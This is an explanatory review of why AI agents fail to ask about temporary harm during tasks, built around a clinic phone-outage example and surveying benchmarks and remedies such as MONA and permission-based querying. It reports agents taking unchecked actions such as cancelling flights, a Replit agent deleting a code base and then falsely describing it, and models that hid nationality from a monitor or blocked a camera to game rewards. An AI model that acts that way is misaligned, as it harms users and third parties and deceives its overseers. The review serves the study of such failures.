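The user's unknown intent appears only in G, which depends only on the final state. C covers penalties along the way, such as the time it takes to read a question or the annoyance of a wrong action, and the agent knows C from the start. At the end of the clinic's move, the phone line works again, whatever happened during the ten days. Every guess about how much the outage matters therefore gives the same G, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The designer could include the outage in C, but would then have to decide in advance how harmful it is, which is what the agent needed to ask.

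This follows from how the model defines reward and would hold at any horizon. One household preference, to serve drinks first, concerns the order of the work, but the benchmark still scores it from the final state. The phone line could count in the same way if the final state included a record of the outage.

The same study tested ordinary reasoning agents, which decide for themselves whether to ask. On ambiguous factual queries, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers didn't steadily improve. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The study's explanation is that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer rather than deciding whether to ask for more information.

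The agents had only a single answer to plan, so higher reasoning effort did not give them a longer horizon. The effect also isn't universal. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that showed one matching record and mentioned a second. When they raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. That agent was checking a database, which interrupts nobody, so more reasoning may encourage agents to look things up and discourage them from asking people.

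### What agents stop to ask

The largest body of data on agents' questions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify why the agent stopped in 500,000 turns of real use. The last column below is an interpretation of those categories.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Could it be an interim question? |
|---|---|---|
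| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Sometimes; an approach can affect the work, the result or both |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Rarely |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Sometimes, though most probably concern the result |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | No |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Yes, though the action may also do lasting damage |

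Asking for approval before acting comes closest to the question about the phone line, and it accounts for about one stop in nine. That figure is hard to interpret because Claude Code requires users to approve each action by default, so the software sends them many interim questions whether or not the model would have asked. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. These interruptions stop some harm, but only after it has begun.

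Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If complex tasks are also longer, this is evidence against the idea that long tasks make agents stop asking altogether. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The data come from a single product that people use almost entirely for software, where a mistake in an intermediate step often harms nobody.

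Experiments can control what an agent doesn't know. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took well-specified tasks and deleted pieces of the instructions, then gave agents a simulated user to consult. They removed four kinds of information:

- **Goals:** what to produce.
- **Constraints:** thresholds, dates, precision, methods and other rules for the work.
- **Inputs:** which file or data source to use.
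- **Context:** background such as jargon or business rules.

Constraints sound like interim preferences, and in MCP-Atlas, the set of short tasks with software tools, they were more valuable to ask about than goals. Access to the user raised success by 29 to 45 percentage points when a constraint was missing and by 23 to 33 points when a goal was missing, and the gain was larger for constraints in all five models. But in TheAgentCompany's office tasks, the gain was larger for goals in three models and for constraints in two. In code repair, it was larger for goals in three of four models and about equal in the fourth.

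A typical missing constraint in LHAW is the budget for a flight or the number of decimal places in a report, which affects whether the result is right. None of the definitions covers harm to other people while the agent works.

An agent that asked about such harm would have gained nothing, because the simulated user answers only questions about the deleted text and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. If the clinic's move were one of these tasks and the booking rule were the deleted text, a question about the phone line would get no useful reply. Asking it would also lower the agent's efficiency score, which is the improvement in results divided by the number of questions.

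Pu and colleagues also varied how busy the user seemed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the prompt described someone sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The executive prompt allowed interruptions only "if proceeding without clarification would lead to a factual failure". This kind of threshold can remove interim questions, and here it comes from the prompt rather than the planning horizon. A ten-day outage leaves no factual error in the finished system, so an agent that followed the instruction literally would not ask the manager about it.

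Agents also tend to ask late. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the two that asked did so, their first question came on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through the work. At that pace the clinic's agent would raise the phone line on about the fifth day of the move, too late for many of the patients. (The missing information in these sessions concerned goals and inputs, so the timing of questions about harm could differ.)

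Researchers do study preferences about how an agent works. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn such preferences from past conversations. In one example, a user corrects an analysis in April so that it covers who uses a product and how, instead of market shares. Six weeks later, the model should apply the same standard to another product. Relevant history helped the three models do this but also led them to make up evidence more often. The data come from only two users, and the models learned from corrections without asking anything. The preferences also shape the content of the finished analysis, so they aren't interim preferences like the one about the phone line.

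No published study appears to separate agents' questions about interim harm from their questions about the end state, or to count how the number of each changes with the planning horizon.

### Acting when they should have stopped

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask or refuse when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should do the job. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, means that it should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, the models did the job correctly in 80.6 percent of the cases where they should have done it, and refused or asked in 59.1 percent of the cases where they should have held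 back.

The models were about as careful when they were only writing a report as when they were about to change something, though one might expect more care before a change. They declined or asked in 63 percent of their responses on tasks that involved a change and in 62 percent on tasks that didn't.

Some failures came from the order in which agents acted. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Asking first which flight the traveller wanted instead would have prevented this. That question is about the end state, so an unanswered steady-state question can also cause harm before the end state is reached. In another task, three models tried to send $5 million from a simulated bank account, and only the low balance stopped them.

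Zhao and colleagues studied a narrower mistake. In their test, a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva. The search results show one reservation but give a count of two, so the agent may be about to cancel another person's flight. Of 36 models released before the newest generation, 23 cancelled the displayed reservation in more than half of their runs. When the search results showed both reservations, six models went ahead with a cancellation that often. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second reservation and never cancelled either one without asking. Results from older models, which include most of the results in this section, may therefore understate how careful current agents are.

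Zhao and colleagues also told 13 of the earlier agents that the action could be undone and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back now acted more often. By the study's standard, an agent may act under doubt if it tells the user while the action can still be reversed. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search reported a second record, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

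This is the closest these experiments come to a case of harm that is later reversed. Restoring a reservation doesn't help a passenger whom the airline turned away in the meantime, just as restoring the phone line doesn't help a patient who called while it was down. If agents treat an action's reversibility as permission to act without saying anything, people may suffer reversible harm that nobody asked them about. The test used only earlier models and measured how often they acted, not what anyone suffered before the restoration.

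Agents have also caused damage outside experiments. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* cites a 2025 *Business Insider* report that an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company's code base during a test and then gave a false account of what it had done. Replit's chief executive apologised. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar type of failure, catalogued by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an agent told to "get rid of" one record deletes the whole database table.

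Such cases show that agents can do serious harm while pursuing a goal, but they are poor evidence for an effect of the horizon. Deleted data is lost permanently unless somebody has a copy, and by the earlier calculations, a longer horizon gives an agent more reason to avoid permanent damage. A longer horizon would therefore have protected the code base. An incident that fitted the theory would involve harm that ended with the job, like the clinic's outage, but such harm is less likely to be reported in the news.

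### Why agents leave questions out

The simplest explanation is that the agent doesn't know there is anything to ask. In one version of the reservation task, the search returned the first match and gave no sign of another, and even the newest models acted in 93 to 100 percent of runs. When the search result included a note that other reservations might match, they acted in 3 to 14 percent. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and a postcode, two of these models changed the wrong customer's account in about one conversation in five, because the search tool returned only that customer. Similarly, if the clinic's records don't show that some patients can book only by phone, its agent won't ask about them at any horizon. More patience or better reasoning would help only if it led the agent to look for them.

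Agents may also fail to recognise a warning that is in front of them. The *AgentAbstain* results suggest this is part of the problem, since models did worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, passing only 28 percent of those pairs. But failed recognition can't explain everything, because information an agent has seen doesn't always affect what it does. In 74 percent of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output. Most of the earlier agents that Zhao and colleagues tested could report the number of matching reservations when asked, and most of those still acted in at least a quarter of their runs.

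Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that developers reward agents for carrying on with a task, and they call the resulting tendency *compliance bias*. Human raters tend to prefer confident, complete replies, many benchmarks count only finished tasks, and companies track how few turns an agent needs. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an agent that uses extra steps to check may run out of steps and get no credit.

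This account plausibly explains why agents ask too little in general, but nobody has measured the effect by training the same model with and without these incentives. It also doesn't fit every model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97 percent of LHAW's runs on MCP-Atlas, and Pu and colleagues judged that it asked too much. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Developers' choices probably have more effect on how often a model asks than any pressure common to all language models.

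The benchmarks that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian criticise could discourage interim questions in particular. The database part of AgentBench scores an agent by comparing the final table with a correct one, and WebArena checks the final state of a website. Such scoring gives an agent a reason to ask about the booking rule, because a wrong rule leaves a wrong table, but no reason to ask about the phone line. A general dislike of interruptions, however, would discourage both questions.

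Scoring only the end state could therefore lead an agent to ask about the booking rule and skip the phone line, just as a long planning horizon would. The two explanations make different predictions if the manager says that the new software will run for ten years instead of ten weeks. A far-sighted agent should then care more about the booking rule relative to the phone line, but an agent that learned only to produce a correct final state has no reason to change its questions, because the correct state is the same in both cases.

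## Design changes that bring interim questions back

An agent might skip the phone-line question because it plans far ahead or because its training rewarded only the finished job. These causes need different fixes, because an agent whose reward never included the outage still won't ask about it if its horizon is shortened. The partial remedies in earlier sections are also limited. Bias optimality helps only when options tie exactly in the long-run average, asking in order of deadline works only if the manager has time for both questions, and conservative exploration can delay harm without preventing it.

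### Shortening the horizon

As shown earlier, an agent with γ = 0.9 and a fee of 5 per question asks about the phone line and guesses the booking rule. If the clinic will use the software for years, guessing the booking rule is the worse mistake, because at γ = 0.999 skipping that question loses 990, compared with about 100 for the phone-line question. The shorter horizon also gives the agent much less reason to avoid permanent damage.

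An intermediate planning horizon can lead the agent to ask both questions. With rescaled returns and a fee of 0.5, this happens when the effective horizon is between about 15 and 195 days. But to find that range, the designer has to know roughly how long the interim phase lasts and how much is at stake in each question. If the fee is above about 0.91, no such range exists.

The assistance game that Turner and colleagues study offers a more principled way to shorten the horizon. The assistant plans with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ until the human corrects it, where p is the chance of a correction at each step. They suggest setting p to one divided by the average wait, because this assumes the least about when the correction will come. If the manager takes five days on average and γ = 0.999, the assistant plans with a factor of about 0.8, an effective horizon of five days. Turner and colleagues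 were surprised that this factor was lower than the original one.

However, the assistant applies this five-day horizon to a reward that itself extends a thousand days ahead, because the reward includes the best return available after the correction. This is why the patient assistant in the earlier example took the phone line down to make a backup.

### Treating every unknown as forbidden

Another approach is to require permission. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows it may change some features and must not change others. It treats the rest as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

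The agent finds its plan by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a total under constraints. The program chooses a visitation frequency x(s, a) for each action a in each state s, subject to the rule

x(s, a) = 0 wherever a forbidden or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

The discount factor can't weaken this rule, although it appears elsewhere in the program. If the phone line is an unknown feature, the agent keeps it working during working hours whether γ is 0.9 or 0.999. The rule also prevents temporary harm, because the agent may not enter a state with the line down even for one step. Most of the side-effect penalties described earlier would barely penalize such an outage.

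The agent still has a reason to ask, since leaving everything unchanged can be inefficient or impossible. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, other routes require moving a box or opening a door, and the user may object to any of these effects. Asking about every feature would be "unbearably tedious", so the agent first discards the questions that can't matter.

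The robot first finds the best route if every unknown feature is free to change, which crosses the carpet. It then finds the best route if the carpet is forbidden, and repeats this with other combinations until no new features appear. The features that at least one of these best routes would change are the *relevant* ones. One of the boxes and one of the doors are irrelevant because no answer about them would change the route. A pruning rule lets the robot skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

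If the agent may ask only once, about at most k features, it has to choose among the relevant ones. For each possible question, it considers the possible answers and calculates how much worse its plan could be than the plan another question would have led to. The largest such shortfall is the question's *maximum regret*, and the agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated six-by-six grids, each with ten carpets that the robot might or might not be allowed to dirty. The method always found the question with the smallest maximum regret and needed less computation than checking every combination. A greedy method that built up the question step by step did nearly as well when the question covered few carpets but fell behind as that number grew. The first method's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four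 of ten relevant carpets. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random choices worked well.

The horizon still affects which question the agent asks, as it does with Regan's worst-case planning. Suppose the clinic's agent can ask permission either to take the phone line down in working hours or to delete the old archive. The first would save 20 a day in night work for ten days, and the second would save 1 a day in storage forever.

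| γ | Gain if it may take the phone line down | Gain if it may delete the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 130 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 191 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 199 | 1,000 |

When the agent can ask only one question about one feature, it asks about the phone line until its effective horizon reaches about 195 days, and about the archive after that. The familiar reversal has mild consequences here. The far-sighted agent never asks about the phone line, so it works ten nights that may have been unnecessary, but the patients still get through.

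The same holds for mistakes in choosing the question. Zhang and colleagues point out that an approximate version of their method can ask a poor question but can't make the agent less safe, because the agent acts only on permissions it has.

In one extension, the user can mark a feature as *revertible*, meaning the agent may change it but must restore it by the end. This makes sense for a door, but marking the phone line as revertible would let the agent keep it down for all ten days without asking.

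The approach also assumes a complete and accurate model of the world. If no feature records which patients have stopped calling, the agent can't ask whether it may lose them. The agent also starts with a known reward function, so it asks what it may change on the way to its goal, but not which booking rule the clinic wants.

### When no plan is allowed yet

The agent may begin without a plan it knows is safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) try to minimize the expected number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. They also require the plan to reach the goal, since otherwise the agent could satisfy every constraint by standing still.

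Suppose there are two ways to do the clinic's move. Both take the online booking page offline. One also takes down the phone line, and the other also locks staff out of the patient records. The agent estimates a 50 percent chance that taking the page offline is acceptable, and a 60 percent chance for each of the other two effects.

Asking about the booking page first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both plans at once. The more obvious strategy, picking the plan most likely to be allowed and asking about its most promising feature (here, the phone line or the records), takes 2.24.

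The paper's first method finds the better order by scoring each question on its expected progress towards both possible conclusions. The agent can stop with a safe plan once it has permission for the booking page and for either the phone line or the records. It can stop without one once a refusal has blocked each plan. For the booking page, the score is

0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75.

A yes meets one of the two conditions for a safe plan, and a no blocks both plans. The phone line and the records each score 0.5.

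This method can still choose questions badly if a safe plan is unlikely. Suppose permission is 90 percent likely for the page and 10 percent likely for each of the others. The first method asks about the page first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second method, which also estimates how likely each conclusion is, asks about the phone line and then the records, and needs 2.09 on average.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on grids with 10 to 14 carpets, with 200 trials at each setting. Both asked nearly as few questions as possible. With 14 carpets, the exact calculation took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either method. The second method stayed closest to the ideal in a larger grid with 40 carpets. The simulated answers were always correct, so the experiments don't show how people would cope with the questions.

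Here the horizon has very little influence on which question the robot asks. It helps determine which plans are worth considering and how quickly a plan must reach the goal to count, but the scores do not include how valuable each plan is. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding those values in future work so that the robot puts more effort into finding good plans. That would probably improve the plans, but it would also give the horizon more influence over the questions.

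### Keeping consent apart from information

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) builds the same idea into a general framework for language-model agents. The agent keeps a record of what it has permission to do, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent or withdrawal changes this record, so the agent can't treat a lack of complaints as permission. If the agent lacks permission for an action, it may ask for permission but may not act, however large the expected benefit.

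Tang and colleagues treat permission as separate from the value of information, although the two interact. An answer can be valuable because it changes what the agent believes or what it is allowed to do. The distinction matters most in the earlier case where the old software also runs the phones, so the line has to be down for the whole move. A sufficiently patient agent didn't ask about the outage there, because it would have gone ahead whatever the manager said.

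Suppose the agent now needs her permission, and she will give it only if the outage is harmless.

| γ | Value of asking if the agent may decide alone | Value of asking if it needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 990 |

The agent now needs permission to replace the old system, so a yes is worth the full benefit of the new one. That benefit grows with the horizon, so a more patient agent has a stronger reason to ask in the same case where patience previously removed that reason completely.

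The drawback is that the manager can refuse something the agent calculates is worthwhile. At γ = 0.999, the agent estimates that the new system gains 1,980 and a harmful outage loses 796, so each refusal gives up 1,184. The manager has an even chance of refusing, so the expected loss is 592. Whether this counts as a loss depends on whose discount factor is right. If the manager looks only fifty days ahead, she may be correct to refuse.

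Even under the framework, a broad permission to "move the appointment system" might cover the outage, so the record has to list the phone line separately.

### Reserved questions and limits on harm

If the agent skips interim questions because it can ask only a fixed number, the designer can reserve some of that number for the interim phase. Suppose the agent has ten questions and γ = 0.999, and the least useful of its ten steady-state questions would gain 0.15 a day, or 149 in total. Replacing it with the phone-line question gains 100, a net loss of 49 by the agent's estimates. If the agent had only one question, reserving it for the phone line would give up 990 to gain 100.

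The horizon hardly affects how the agent ranks questions within the reserved part. If several harms each last for the same ten days, a longer horizon multiplies the value of asking about each by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Sorting the questions by phase is harder, because some concern both phases, such as whether the clinic can lose a patient for good. An agent could also use up the reserve on trivial questions about the first ten days.

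Tang and colleagues also propose separate budgets, but they divide them by type of burden, such as interruptions, questions and loss of privacy. They discount these burdens with the same γ as the rewards, so a fixed budget gets tighter as the horizon lengthens. A budget of 10 allows one question a day forever at γ = 0.9, but only about one every 105 days at γ = 0.999. A designer who used this formula could create the shortage that pushes out interim questions. An undiscounted weekly limit would avoid this.

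Instead of reserving questions, a designer can limit harm at each step. The form of the limit matters. In the original clinic example, daytime work has an expected loss of 40 a day, so a limit of 50 on the expected loss would let the agent take the line down without asking. Tang and colleagues instead limit the probability of a severe loss:

probability(loss > H) ≤ ε.

With H = 50 and ε = 5 percent, the 50 percent chance of losing 80 breaks the limit at every horizon, so the agent has to ask the manager or work at night.

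Somebody still has to choose a value for H, and Turner and colleagues note that constraints, like reward functions, are hard to specify. The agent could ask the manager how many patients may fail to get through in a day. That is itself an interim question, but the answer would cover every action that cuts patients off, so it might replace several narrower questions.

### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

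*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that lets the agent ask about harm before anyone suffers it. ReQueST first learns from recorded behaviour how the world responds to actions. It then makes up stretches of behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The agent begins the real task only after it has learned to predict these labels.

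ReQueST uses four rules to choose what to show:

- behaviour whose labels it is most uncertain about
- behaviour that it predicts will earn the most reward, to catch mistakes it would otherwise exploit
- behaviour that it predicts will earn the least
- behaviour that differs most from what the person has already labelled

The rule that looks for low reward could help with interim harm. Reddy and colleagues include it because the agent otherwise sees too few unsafe examples to recognise them, and they say they don't consider it a stand-in for the value of information. The clinic's agent expects daytime work to lose more than night work, so the low-reward rule would show the manager a move that takes the phone line down during working hours. It would do so even if the made-up stretch ran for years, because nothing that happens later makes the outage look better.

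In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal, then started from the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. Agents that asked only about their real behaviour during training never learned where the trap was and failed 75 percent of the time. The test strongly favours ReQueST, because the other agents almost never came near the trap while training.

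ReQueST also has drawbacks. If the agent builds its model of the world by acting at random, it may cause harm while doing so, although it can reuse the model for many later tasks. A clinic would need records of earlier moves instead. Made-up behaviour can also be too strange for a person to judge. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when it showed only realistic behaviour, but in the test with the trap it had to show positions that the agent couldn't have reached from its starting point.

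All the answers came from simulated users. The three labels have fixed values, so if the manager marks both a phone outage and a permanently lost patient as unsafe, the agent treats them as equally bad. It would need a finer scale to decide which outages are worth avoiding.

### Approval at each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to look only one step ahead and leave the long view to an overseer. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns

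reward = immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action leads to. The agent gains nothing from later rewards, so it has no incentive to set up a plan that would pay off only through steps the overseer didn't foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In one test, a language model summarized loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the wording of the summary, where a monitor didn't notice it. With MONA, its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

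Step-by-step approval could help the clinic in two ways. An overseer who reads "take the phone line down at nine on Monday" can withhold approval, even if the finished system would be excellent. She can also approve of the agent's decision to ask the manager about the line, which training on the finished system would never reward. Both require her to think of the patients. If she judges each action by its benefit over the next thousand days, her approval brings back the long horizon. None of the experiments included interim harm or gave the agent a person to question.

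The size of a step also matters. If the whole move is one step, a single approval covers all ten days. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, which means more approvals for the same job. (These approvals happen during training, so they take up the overseer's time and not the manager's.)

They also describe a version in which the agent looks M steps ahead and relies on approval for anything later. Unlike with a discount factor, rewards count almost fully up to the cutoff and not at all afterwards. With a ten-day cutoff and no discounting, the clinic's agent would count the phone-line answer's full value of 100 and leave the booking rule to the overseer.

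One experiment varied this horizon directly. A simulated agent had to push a box into a hole while a camera watched, and could earn extra reward by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. The agent was more likely to block the camera when its horizon was longer. However, when the overseer's approval was unreliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. A designer who shortens the horizon therefore depends more on reliable approval.

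Good approval is hard to provide. Farquhar and colleagues found that the loan model began hiding nationality again when approval was based on letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scoring the result. Approval that ignores outcomes is safer, but it limits the agent to strategies the overseer can appreciate. They illustrate this loss with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder but that proved to be brilliant. They judged MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

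Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the camera test with a learned one.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval was harmless mainly because it usually failed at the task. Heath attributes the failures to too little optimisation. That agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the other two, so the table probably overstates how much learned approval reduces task performance.

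### Written rules for language models

Developers can also tell a model in words when to ask and what to avoid. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists asking more clarifying questions "than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. It also says Claude shouldn't take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if someone asks it to.

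Because of the word "or", the second rule covers some reversible harm. A phone outage that left emergency patients without help would be severe even if the line came back the next day. An outage that only made it hard to book routine appointments for ten days would probably be neither severe nor irreversible, in which case the rule gives the agent no reason to ask.

A separate passage covers conflicts between the company that deploys Claude and the people who use it. Claude should generally follow the company's instructions, but not if doing so would cause significant harm to third parties. The clinic's patients are third parties, and the harm doesn't have to be lasting. However, the passage applies to harm that Claude already recognises, and the clinic's agent doesn't know whether the outage would be harmful.

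The constitution also asks Claude to be "broadly safe", which it defines as not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. An agent could meet this definition while the phone line was down, since the manager could still stop or correct it at any time. The oversight rule and the severe-harm rule protect against different failures, and a moderate, temporary outage can fall outside both.

None of these rules mentions a discount factor, so a longer task doesn't automatically weaken them. Their effect depends on how the model interprets words such as "severe" and "necessary". To cover the clinic's outage, a developer could add a rule to ask before cutting people off, even briefly, from a service they rely on. This has the drawback described in Anthropic's first warning, since many harmless maintenance jobs also interrupt a service.

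### More questions, less careful answers

Most of these remedies add questions or approvals, and people may stop reading them. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of its coding agent use automatic approval more often than new users do. This may be because they have stopped reading the requests, though it may partly reflect a change in how they supervise the agent. None of the studies described here measures how much less carefully people answer as the number of questions grows.

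A small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose the manager reads a request to take the phone line down with probability q, and otherwise approves it without reading. If she reads it, she answers correctly. The agent needs permission and takes any yes at face value. Its expected loss per day is then

½ × [80(1 − q) + 20q] = 40 − 30q.

If she reads every request, the loss is 10 a day, as in the original example. An agent that never asks works at night and loses 20 a day. Asking is therefore better only if she reads more than two thirds of the requests.

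An agent that calculated the value of information and knew q would avoid this problem. If the manager read fewer than two thirds of the requests, the agent wouldn't trust a yes enough to act on it, and would keep working at night. The permission rule has no such safeguard, because verifying that the manager clicked "approve" doesn't establish that she read the question.

If she reads 90 percent of requests when the agent sends five, the expected loss from asking about the phone line is 13 a day. If she reads only half when it sends forty, the loss rises to 25. In the second case, the agent has a one in four chance of taking down, with permission, a line the clinic needs, whereas an agent that never asked would have left it up.
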